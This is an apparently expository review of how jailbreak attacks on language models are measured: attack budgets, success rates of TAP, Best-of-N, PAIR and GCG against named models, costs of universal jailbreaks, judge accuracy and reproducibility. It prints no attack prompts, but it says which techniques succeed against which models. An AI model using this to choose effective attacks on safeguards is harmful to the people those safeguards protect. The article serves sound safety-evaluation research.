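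The decline for PAIR also fits the pattern of unequal requests. If every PAIR prompt had the same 96% chance of a harmful verdict, only 66% (0.96¹⁰) would have passed all ten times. The actual figure was 80%, which suggests that most prompts passed every time and a smaller group of borderline ones accounted for the failures.

The stricter rule did not change the ranking of the attacks. The numbers are rough, though; one comparison used only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict moves the rate by ten points. The researchers also leave open whether the results apply to commercial models, which usually have stronger training and additional safeguards. In the other half of the study, they applied the repeated check while generating attacks and found that this recovered much of the loss.

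### Comparing attacks on equal budgets

An attack's rank may hold under a stricter definition of success but still depend on how many attempts the attack gets. Researchers commonly run each method with its original settings, so one may get five attempts at a request and another a hundred. He and colleagues re-ran 11 published attacks on 200 base requests, allowing each attack up to 100 calls to the target model per request. Attempts at a request stopped as soon as a judge accepted an answer.

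They count each answer generated by the target as one call, including refusals, blocked answers, and answers that an attack uses only for preparation. Ten answers requested in one batch count as ten calls. Without these rules, much of an attack's searching could go uncounted. The target models ran at a temperature of 0, so extra calls helped mainly by letting an attack try different prompts rather than retry the same one.

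On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, whether TAP or Best-of-N succeeded more often depended on the number of calls allowed per request. TAP uses a language model to grow a tree of candidate prompts and prune the weak ones, while Best-of-N alters the text at random. With five calls per request, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N had reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%.

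The Best-of-N results also show that the simple formula can mislead when some requests are harder to jailbreak than others. A rate of 43.5% after five calls corresponds to about 11% per call. If that rate had held for every request, practically none of the 200 would have resisted all 100 calls, but eight did. A tester who extrapolated from the first five calls would have missed these resistant requests, which may be what interests a defender most.

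Simple methods did well when every method had the same number of calls. Averaged over five target models, Best-of-N, which uses no attacking model, succeeded on 81.3% of requests, compared with 70.3% for TAP. A set of eight handwritten templates reached 90.7% with at most eight calls. A method in which a language model rewords the request had the highest success rate, 98.7%, with an average of 3.9 calls to the target. But it made many calls to its attacking model first, and He and colleagues found no automated method that needed few calls to both the attacking model and the target.

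The best measure of an attacker's effort depends on what the attacker is short of. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) object to fixed query budgets because the computation used by different attacks can vary by orders of magnitude, so equal numbers of queries can involve very unequal effort. In response, He and colleagues argue that nobody outside the company can measure the computation inside a closed model, and that a total for computation doesn't show how often the attacker had to query the target. Queries are the better measure for a person attacking a commercial service, where each failure may bring a ban closer, while computation is better for a researcher with an open model and fixed hardware.

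Neither measure includes the time spent writing the eight templates. He and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also leave out attacks that unfold over a conversation. A judge's false positives can also distort their rates, because they accumulate as the number of calls grows. Even so, a curve showing the success rate at every budget up to 100 is far more useful than a single figure, because readers can look up the rate for the budget they expect an attacker to have.

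### What it means to find nothing

If a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true probability of success may still be above zero. If that probability is *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. A higher *p* would make 300 failures even less likely, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing three by the number of attempts.

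A bound of 1% is less comforting if the attacker can try repeatedly, because an attack with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. To be equally confident that the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is below 10%, the tester would need about 2,840 attempts without a success.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 attempts were independent. Ten prompts sent 30 times each at a temperature of 0 would provide little more evidence than ten attempts. The bound applies to the average success rate across requests. If one request in 200 always succeeded and the others never did, 300 attempts on randomly chosen requests would all fail 22% of the time. If the judge overlooks a quarter of real successes, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.3%.

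The choice of attacks matters more than any of these corrections. The bound applies only to further attempts of the same kind, so it does not cover an attacker who adapts the search to the defence, as Nasr and colleagues did. A report of a null result should therefore describe the attacks as well as give their number.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures effort in money and applies the rule of three to two models on which the testers found nothing. In June and July 2026, they tested Claude Fable 5, GPT‑5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and some earlier models on requests about weapons and cyberattacks.

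The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks rather than prompts that worked once. They define a universal jailbreak as a technique that succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, each with 72 requests. Half of the requests asked for specific technical information, and the rest were less technical but plainly harmful.

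The team collected 67 building blocks for candidate prompts, mostly from public sources, and adapted them because providers tend to block well-known prompts. The blocks can combine in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500.

Testing every candidate on all 360 requests would have been very expensive. Each candidate was therefore tested first on eight requests in each domain. If it succeeded on at least four in a domain, it was tested on 24 new requests there, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, on all 72 requests in that domain. A weak candidate with a true success rate of 20% passes the first stage only about 6% of the time, while one with a rate of 85% almost always passes. The 72 requests include those from the earlier stages, so the final score is not based entirely on held-out requests, but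 the lenient early thresholds limit the resulting bias.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by the red-teamer | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |

Claude Fable 5, GPT‑5.6 Sol and their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT‑5.5, resisted the jailbreaks. The red-teamer's experience made a great difference against the other two models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the candidates the red-teamer chose were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. A skilled attacker could expect to need only one or two candidates against Grok, so the $58 is closer to the price for someone who has the toolkit but doesn't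 know which parts of it work.

For models that broke, the average cost in the table is what the team spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. By that method, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of only $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. Timm and colleagues also estimate what a single attacker would spend, and there the figure for the same model and domain is $206. The estimate is roughly a product:

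cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

The imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and, if at least half succeed, continues until it has been tried on 103. A sample of 103 is enough to distinguish a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker technique and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger. If one candidate in ten passes the first check, the attacker needs an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5, attempts per candidate instead of 103. The estimate also treats near-duplicates as partly the same discovery, because 60 versions of one idea are harder to find at random than 60 separate ideas.

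The dollar amounts depend heavily on these assumptions. Without the initial check, the median cost across domains rises from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5. But the order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried. The leaderboard is therefore more reliable for ranking the models' safeguards than for estimating what an attack would cost, especially since the prices leave out the work of building the toolkit.

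### How strong the leaderboard's null results are

For models that no candidate jailbroke, the figure is a minimum cost, because a cost per discovery can't be calculated from zero discoveries. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, the rule of three puts the share that would work below 0.3%. An attacker drawing from the same collection would then need to test more than 330 candidates on average to find one that works. Timm and colleagues use such a bound to conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200.

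This claim is too strong, because the bound is on the average cost, and some lucky attackers would spend less. If the share were exactly 0.3%, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within the first 100 candidates. The same $14,200 figure applies to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where random search found nothing, so it reflects the limits of the search more than the strength of any model.

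Errors in the automated judging also weaken the biology result. People who checked a sample found that the judging had missed a third of the real jailbreaks in that domain. If it missed a third of every candidate's successes, a technique that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67% and usually fall short of the 75% threshold. The misses cannot have been that uniform, because ten of the red-teamer's candidates reached the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3, the earlier model. Still, "no universal jailbreak found" is weaker evidence in biology than in the cyber domain, where the judging missed only 11%.

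Members of the team read 100 randomly chosen answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT‑5.5, which provides a check on whether the judging overlooked successful attacks. After a second review, they counted no jailbreaks. By the rule of three, the success rate on each model could still be as high as 3%, which is much too low for the typical candidate to be universal. The check does not rule out a rare candidate that works, and neither model is among the four in the table.

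The largest gap in the evidence is that the team tested only attacks that were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the target's responses. It excluded attacks that search against a live target because running them across so many candidates and requests would have required too many resources, although it acknowledges that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The two models that held up therefore passed a test that two competitors failed badly, but they were not tested against an attacker who revises a prompt after every failure.

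FAR.AI promised to keep the leaderboard current, but on 11 November 2026 *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave the July results for the same four models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models, but it measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds rather than the cost of a universal jailbreak. For GPT‑6.2 Astra, tested in November, that chance was 1.4% on requests about chemical weapons and 2.9% on requests about biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. Given only the single-attempt rate, GPT‑6.2 Astra's biological figure after 100 independent attempts at each request could be anywhere from 2.9% to 95%, depending on how evenly the successes are spread across requests.

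In Gray Swan's November contest, successes were also spread very unevenly among attackers. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. If every participant had had a 2.8% chance with each message, almost everyone who sent 200 messages would have succeeded at least once, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. Yet only 1,179 people broke any model. Some of the others may have given up early, but those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each.

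## How answers are judged as harmful or harmless

In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. In one of their examples, the model appeared to explain how to make a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result and read the full answers. Most were vacuous or incoherent, and the ones about explosives contained nothing anyone could act on. However, GPT-4 had not refused, and many studies at the time counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success.

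StrongREJECT, the judge they proposed instead, has a language model decide whether an answer is a refusal (1 or 0) and rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and so does a rambling answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25)/2, or 0.5. The formula does not check whether the answer is true, so a ginger cake recipe could score close to 1 even if the bakery's model confidently invented every quantity in it.

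To test the StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues had five people label 1,361 answers on the same scale from 0 to 1. On average, a search for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 too high, while StrongREJECT was off by 0.01. The phrase search also tended to rank attacks in the opposite order from the labellers, with a rank correlation of −0.39 on GPT-3.5, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

### Whether jailbroken answers lose quality

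Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less able to help. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so any drop in score would reflect ability rather than willingness. They also tested GPT-4o on harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

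Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken, using questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke the models, and marked their answers. If a model normally solves 90% of the problems but only 45% of those it answers once jailbroken, it has lost half its accuracy. The loss reached 92% for attacks in which a language model rewrites the prompt, but long prompts full of example conversations reduced accuracy very little. PAIR, one of the rewriting attacks, had been among the most effective in Souly and colleagues' tests. PAIR's results may differ between the two studies because a small change to a mathematics problem changes its answer, while an open-ended request can be reworded somewhat with less effect.

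Jailbreaks reduce performance much less in newer, more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost only 7.7%. A judge therefore has to check what a jailbroken answer contains rather than assume it is useless.

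### Keywords and trained classifiers

Searching for refusal phrases takes very little computation, which helps explain its popularity. In *JailbreakEval*, Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 90 jailbreak studies and found that it was the second most common way of judging answers. They also tested 20 automated judges on answers with human labels. On one set, a widely used phrase list caught 94% of the successful jailbreaks, but only 53% of the answers it counted as successes really were. Such lists can also miss successes. If a list includes "illegal", detailed instructions for doing something illegally will be counted as a refusal when they contain that word.

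A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and returns a verdict or a score. Companies offer some classifiers for moderating ordinary online content, and these mainly detect openly abusive or violent language. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 97% of the successful jailbreaks in the same set, probably because calm technical instructions contain little of that language. Its accuracy was still 68% because most of the answers were harmless and it did not flag them, so accuracy alone is a poor reason to trust a judge.

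Classifiers built for safety testing can also do badly on answers to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four such classifiers with human labels and found them right only slightly more than half the time when harmful and harmless answers were equally common. One of them, JailJudge, had a 48% to 64% chance, depending on the attack, of scoring a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B higher than a harmless one. Changing the score needed for a "harmful" verdict cannot fix that, because the scores hardly separate the two groups.

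The test was unusually hard, though, because it included only answers that a trained version of StrongREJECT had already flagged, so it had no obvious refusals. People considered only 1,437 of these 6,642 answers (22%) harmful. The same version had shown almost no bias in Souly and colleagues' test, but in the newer study Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts at a request, which created far more chances for false positives.

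### Rubrics and case-by-case guidelines

A language model with a written rubric can consider an answer's meaning, and one such model was the best judge on the set described above. It caught 75% of the successes, and 92% of the answers it flagged were real successes. However, a general rubric leaves the model to decide what a useful answer to each request would contain.

*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that keyword matching was still the main way to judge answers. It has a separate guideline for each of 200 harmful questions, listing the things and actions that a useful answer must include. As a harmless example, a guideline for a ginger cake recipe might list the amount of flour, the amount of ginger, the oven temperature and the baking time. The judge only has to check which of these points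 the answer contains, and the score is the share of points found.

They then collected failed answers of five kinds and measured how often each judge counted them as successes.

| Kind of failed answer | No refusal phrase found | HarmBench's instructions | StrongREJECT's rubric | Case guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to help, then refuses | 8% | 31% | 22% | 6% |
| Declines, then gives general advice | 36% | 13% | 25% | 9% |
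| Restates the request in other words | 88% | 64% | 17% | 5% |
| Repeats words or produces gibberish | 74% | 36% | 11% | 4% |
| Answers a different question | 73% | 22% | 39% | 7% |

The guidelines did best in every row. The percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the answers into these groups, and a few of the answers did contain some harmful information. The guidelines also made different judge models agree more closely. The variance between three models scoring the same answers was 0.008 with the guidelines, compared with 0.043 to 0.045 with three earlier scoring systems.

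The older judges also labeled some harmful answers as harmless. They tended to do this with answers to PAIR because these came with safety warnings and an educational tone. With DeepInception, which places the request inside nested stories, the answers contained so much irrelevant story that the judges missed the harmful parts.

Some attacks had published success rates above 90%, but the best of the ten that Huang and colleagues tested scored only about 30%. Part of that gap comes from a different definition of success. Their score is the average share of guideline points found in the answers, so a model that gave half the points for every question would score 50%, even though a simpler rule might count every answer as a success. The researchers also judged only the first 512 tokens of each answer, which could exclude later points. Every point counts equally, so an answer to the cake request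 could score 75% and still lack the one quantity the rival baker needed.

Guidelines of this kind measure how much an answer helps someone do harm, but for some harms the tone also matters. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two ratings from 0 to 2, one for whether the answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives usable help. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. An answer that cheerfully endorses a crime but offers no practical information counts as a violation, and so does one that condemns the crime and then explains how to commit it. A reader who cares only about practical danger would want the two kinds of violation reported separately.

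### Human experts

Researchers usually check automated judges against people, but people can also be wrong or apply different definitions. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model had tried to comply, so they could label malware harmful even if it would never run. Souly and colleagues wanted to know how much an answer would help an attacker, and such malware would help very little. The two sets of labels could disagree about many answers even if every labeller applied their definition correctly.

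Agreement between people can be high. Two experts gave the same verdict on 93% of 700 answers in Huang and colleagues' study. Nine reviewers of 40 answers for the MLCommons benchmark reached an agreement score of 0.88 on whether an answer was a violation, but only 0.54 on its tone and 0.63 on how much usable help it gave. One person labelled the remaining answers used to check the automated judge.

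Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that their labels are right. Two reviewers who know no chemistry could easily agree that fluent but false instructions were dangerous. Nikolić and colleagues point out that judging whether a bomb design would work takes considerable expertise, and that a language model used as the judge may lack that expertise. The bakery owner can judge more reliably by checking the answer against the recipe card.

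### One set of attacks and three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, with 50 harmful requests each. They judged the results in three ways: by searching for refusal phrases, with a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, and with Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's rubric, where a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives averages over the three models.

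| Attack | No refusal phrase found | Trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR (prompt revised after feedback) | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| Rewriting by the target model itself | 88% | 15% | 23% |
| DeepInception (layers of fiction) | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| GCG (added string of text) | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63% | 7% | 37% |
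| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| Examples of harmful answers | 14% | 1% | 15% |
| Plain requests | 13% | 1% | 8% |

Translation, which used four languages including Scots Gaelic, ranks first under the phrase search, at 96.0%, and last under the rubric, at 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final answers chosen for Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. The result supports Souly and colleagues' doubts about such attacks, but small models may understand these languages much less well than GPT-4 does.

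Persuasion ranks seventh under the phrase search but first under the rubric. The first-place ranking should be treated with some caution because Qwen3-30B, which applied the rubric, also wrote the persuasive prompts, and nobody had checked its accuracy as a judge in this setting. The classifier found no successes for DeepInception, while the rubric found 56 in 150 cases. Without human labels for individual answers, it is unclear which judge was wrong or whether they were applying different definitions. The attacks were also allowed different numbers of attempts, and the procedures differed in how they chose among several answers.

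Changing the number of attempts each method was allowed reversed another ranking, even with the same judge. On Vicuna, rewriting had a success rate of 64% under the rubric, and DeepInception had 32%. The researchers then let DeepInception collect five answers per request instead of one, and cut rewriting from five searches to one. Rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. Cutting the searches also reduced the variety of prompts that rewriting could try, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

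### A vote among five judges

One response to unreliable judges is to use several. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. A scoring model flagged possible jailbreaks during the attacks. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed each flagged answer, and Franco counted an answer as a jailbreak only if at least four judges rated it harmful.

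The panel rejected many of the answers the scorer had flagged. For PAIR attacks on Opus 4.8, it confirmed only 15.5% of them. The judges also differed greatly in strictness. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 20.0% of the flagged answers, while GPT-6 Astra Pro accepted 66.5%. The four-of-five rule was therefore stricter than it may sound, because whenever Gemini voted no, the other four judges all had to vote yes.

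Franco kept the individual votes, so readers can see how the threshold changes the result. The table covers the two attacks used on all three models, which were a tree search for prompts (TAP) and a single persuasive rewording.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 2 | 9.9% | 4.1% | 9.8% |
| At least 3 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
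| At least 4 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold, which is much better evidence than a single figure. The order of the other two depends on the threshold. Fable 5.1's higher rate may partly reflect a stronger attacker, because Franco used a different attacking model against it.

Blank replies account for some of Fable 5's advantage. It returned text in only 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When Franco excluded blank replies, the tree search succeeded about equally often against Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%), but persuasion still succeeded less often against Fable 5 (0.7%, compared with 3.1%). Blank replies protect against misuse, so the overall rates are still the relevant measure of how often an attack gets through.

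The panel saw only answers that the scorer had flagged, so it could remove false positives but not recover successes the scorer had missed. Franco also did not check the panel against human labels on a large scale. In a small sample of unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational frame, and most of these then supplied what the attacker wanted. A human or automated judge that read only the opening would misjudge the answers that went on to comply.

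More votes help less when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which its four classifiers agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. When three classifiers all misjudged an answer, the fourth's accuracy fell as low as 17%. Franco's judges are much newer models and may not share the same weaknesses, but their agreement alone doesn't establish that.

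### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often a judge errs, it is possible to correct the overall rate without correcting each verdict. With the true positive rate under its other name, sensitivity, the relation from the bakery's test is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 2% of answers are real successes, and the judge correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 10% of the failures. The observed success rate is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98, or 11.6%. Only 1.8 percentage points of this come from real successes, so about 16% of the flagged answers are real successes. Even though the judge seems accurate, the observed rate is almost six times the true rate because failures far outnumber successes.

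Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language-model judges:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here the correction gives (0.116 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 2%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. This would give 1.8%, because it removes the false alarms but does not add back the harmful answers the judge missed.

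The tester has to estimate the judge's error rates from a sample of answers labelled by humans, and small errors in these estimates matter when successes are rare. If the tester estimated the false-positive rate at 8% instead of 10%, the corrected success rate would be 4.4%, more than twice the true rate. An estimate of 12% would make the corrected rate slightly negative. Estimating a false-positive rate of about 10% to within two percentage points takes roughly 860 hand-labelled failures.

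*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unreliable when the judge barely distinguishes successes from failures. With a sensitivity of 55% and a false-positive rate of 45%, the correction divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes ten points in the corrected rate.

The formula can give impossible results on real data, as it does for the MLCommons benchmark. On 859 human-labelled answers, the benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of acceptable answers. In the benchmark itself, the judge flagged 11.08% of answers to plain requests and 18.65% of answers to jailbreaks. With these figures, the formula gives true violation rates of −59% and −42%.

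The judge most likely had a lower false-positive rate on the benchmark than on the labelled sample, which came from a different set of requests and models. If a judge flags violations more often than acceptable answers, the violation rate it reports cannot be lower than its false-positive rate. The judge's false-positive rate must therefore have been at most 18.65% on the benchmark's answers to jailbreaks and at most 11.08% on the answers to plain requests. Maple and colleagues consider the judge stable enough for ranking models, but they warn against treating the absolute rates as precise and acknowledge that its errors may vary between conditions. If its false-positive rate was higher on the strangely formatted answers that jailbreaks produce, some of the 7.57-point increase they measured would come from the judge's errors.

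### False alarms over many answers

The correction above applies to individual answers, and does not account for the false alarms that build up when a single answer judged harmful counts as a success, as they did for Best-of-N. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, independently of one another. With 100 answers per request, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the tester would report about 63% of requests as successful jailbreaks.

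Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 answers from Llama 2 to each of their 50 requests, sent unchanged at a temperature of 0.8. With one answer per request, the success rate was 0% under all three judging procedures. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% under the phrase search, 80% under the trained classifier and 50% under the rubric. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

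A false-positive rate of only 0.7% per answer could produce a figure of 50% without any real successes. But one of the researchers read answers by hand and estimated that about 42% of the requests had at least one real success. These were informal, personal judgements, but they closely matched the rubric's on the cases that had passed it. This suggests that most of the 50% was real and that one refusal from this model is weak evidence of safety.

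*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for a request instead of stopping at the first. If the tester in the harmless-model example required three flagged answers out of 100, the share of requests wrongly counted would fall from 63% to 8%. Even with a judge that made no mistakes, though, this rule would catch only 8% of requests for which one answer in 100 was harmful, compared with 88% of those for which one in 20 was. A tester looking for rare failures would do better to keep every flagged answer and have someone read it in full.

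## Why published success rates are hard to reproduce and compare

People use "reproduction" for three different checks, and a failure means something different in each. Suppose a researcher wants to check a report that the bakery owner's story technique extracted a true quantity for three of eight requests. Resending the owner's saved stories to the same model would show how much of the result was luck. Writing new stories from the owner's description would show whether the description contains everything that made the technique work. Trying the technique on a rival chain's model would show whether it exploits a general weakness or a quirk of one system.

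| Aim | What the researcher needs | What commonly gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same test | The exact prompts, requests, settings, judge and model version | Withheld prompts, unstated settings, a model that the provider has retired, updated or repaired |
| Rebuild the technique from its paper | A complete description, preferably with code | Missing code, templates or default values |
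| Find the same effect on another model | A working version of the technique and a comparable test | Different safeguards or abilities, prompts tuned to the original target |

Publishing a successful jailbreak can also make it impossible to reproduce. If the owner publishes the stories and the chain retrains its model to refuse them, a later researcher who gets only refusals learns that the retraining worked on those stories. The original result may still have been correct, but nobody can confirm it unless somebody kept the old model. Outsiders can keep a copy of an open model but not a closed one, and researchers who rent access to an open model may still lose it. Maple and colleagues selected ten open models for the MLCommons benchmark and lost access to two shortly afterwards, when the hosting company changed its catalogue.

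### A public archive of prompts

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) described the problem early. Many jailbreak studies withheld their prompts, relied on unreleased code, or attacked commercial services that kept changing. They also calculated costs and success rates in incompatible ways. Some websites where users had shared jailbreaks were already offline.

Chao and colleagues' main remedy was a public archive. Each entry holds the base request, the prompt sent, the model's answer, the verdict and the number of queries. Their benchmark has 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a question about businesses that have misused donations. The harmless requests show whether a model resists jailbreaks only because it refuses too much. Shared code fixes the system prompts, message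 formatting and sampling settings. They chose not to standardise the attacks, because a serious attack on a defended model has to adapt to the defence.

With a stored prompt, anyone can repeat a test on an open model. The stored answers are useful for longer, because researchers can score them again with a better judge years after the model is gone. But an archive can't preserve a closed model, and it covers only the attacks people submit. Within two months of the benchmark's first release, other groups were using parts of it, including the developers of Google's Gemini 1.5.

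### Settings that papers leave out

Success rates can vary widely even when the attack, the target and the requests are nominally the same. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG, an attack that adds a string of text to a request, against Llama 3.1 8B in six setups that a researcher might reasonably choose.

| Message format | Text the attack may add | Numerical precision | Success rate |
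|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face default | Strict filter | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's recommended format | Filter from a common GCG package | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's recommended format | Strict filter | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta's recommended format | Unusual characters allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's recommended format | Strict filter | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict filter | 16-bit | 47% |

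The message format is the markers and fixed text that software adds around a user's words before the model reads them. The filter removes strings a user couldn't type into a chat window, and Beyer and colleagues found that widely used versions of the attack often let such strings through. In another experiment, mishandling one space character, invisible in the printed answer, lowered GCG's success rate by 28%. A reader who knows only that somebody ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B can't tell which of these setups produced the reported success rate.

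Attacks with the same name can also have different settings. Beyer and colleagues describe PAIR as needing up to 60 answers from the target for each request, whereas Nguyen and colleagues allowed it nine and ran GCG for 250 steps instead of the usual 500. Nguyen and colleagues state that they adapted the attacks to their equipment and were not trying to match the original rates, but a later table that listed only "PAIR" and "GCG" would omit these changes. Their paper also draws on a thesis that does not fully specify which answers each judge received, so they had to add an account of this later.

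Having the code does not guarantee that a rerun will produce identical results. Chouldechova and colleagues tried to repeat the tests of Generation Exploitation, an attack that changes only how the target model samples its words. The original number format made the calculations unstable on their machines, so they switched to another. After the switch, a setting that should always have produced the same answer occasionally produced two slightly different ones, possibly because the software had split the model across several processors.

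Chance also makes success rates harder to compare. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, and it applies only to new requests of the same kind. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used as few as 40 requests, and researchers who test on part of a larger set often do not explain how they chose that part.

### Rebuilding 30 attacks

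*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test covered here of whether a paper contains enough detail to rebuild its attack. One AI agent reads the paper, including the appendices, and writes a detailed plan. A second turns the plan into code, and a third checks the code against the plan line by line. The program then runs with the original paper's requests, target model and judge, as far as possible, so that its success rate can be compared with the published one. Building an attack took 28 minutes on average.

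They rebuilt 30 attacks, counting variants separately: 22 with the help of official code and 8 from the text alone. The new success rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones because high and low results cancelled out. Fourteen attacks scored above their published rates, fourteen scored below and two matched them exactly. The typical gap was about six points, and differences ranged from 16 points below to 20 above.

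A six-point difference is still close. If an attack's true success rate is 85%, and two teams each test it on their own random sample of 50 requests, their results will differ by almost six points on average through chance alone. Two runs on the same requests should differ less. Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within five points of the published rate, so most of these papers, together with any code, contained what a competent reader needed to reproduce the result.

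The overall average also obscures a difference between the two groups. The eight text-only versions averaged 4.5 points below the published rates, while the 22 with code averaged 2 points above. The procedure itself raised the overall average. Whenever a first version fell more than ten points short, a longer-running agent looked for the cause and revised the version, but versions that overshot were not checked this way. Six attacks went through this extra step. Without it, the overall average would have been one to two points below the published rates.

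A rebuilt attack also fails to reproduce a result when its success rate is much higher than the published one. One version of SATA, an attack that hides key words and has the model fill them in, had a published rate of 68%, but the rebuilt version reached 88%. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to stronger retries, so they had built a somewhat different attack. They also audited four rebuilt attacks by hand against the original code and found the core method intact in all four, including one that exceeded its published rate by 13.5 points.

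To measure what code contributes, they built five attacks both with and without it. The average success rate was 66.5% from the papers' text alone and 86.3% with the code, while the papers reported 77.0%. Attacks that consist mainly of a template gained about five points, and GTA, a complicated multi-turn attack, gained 49. The code mostly supplied details the papers had left out, such as default values, retry rules and the exact layout of messages. The average gain probably overstates the usual benefit, because the five included the attacks that had most exceeded their published rates.

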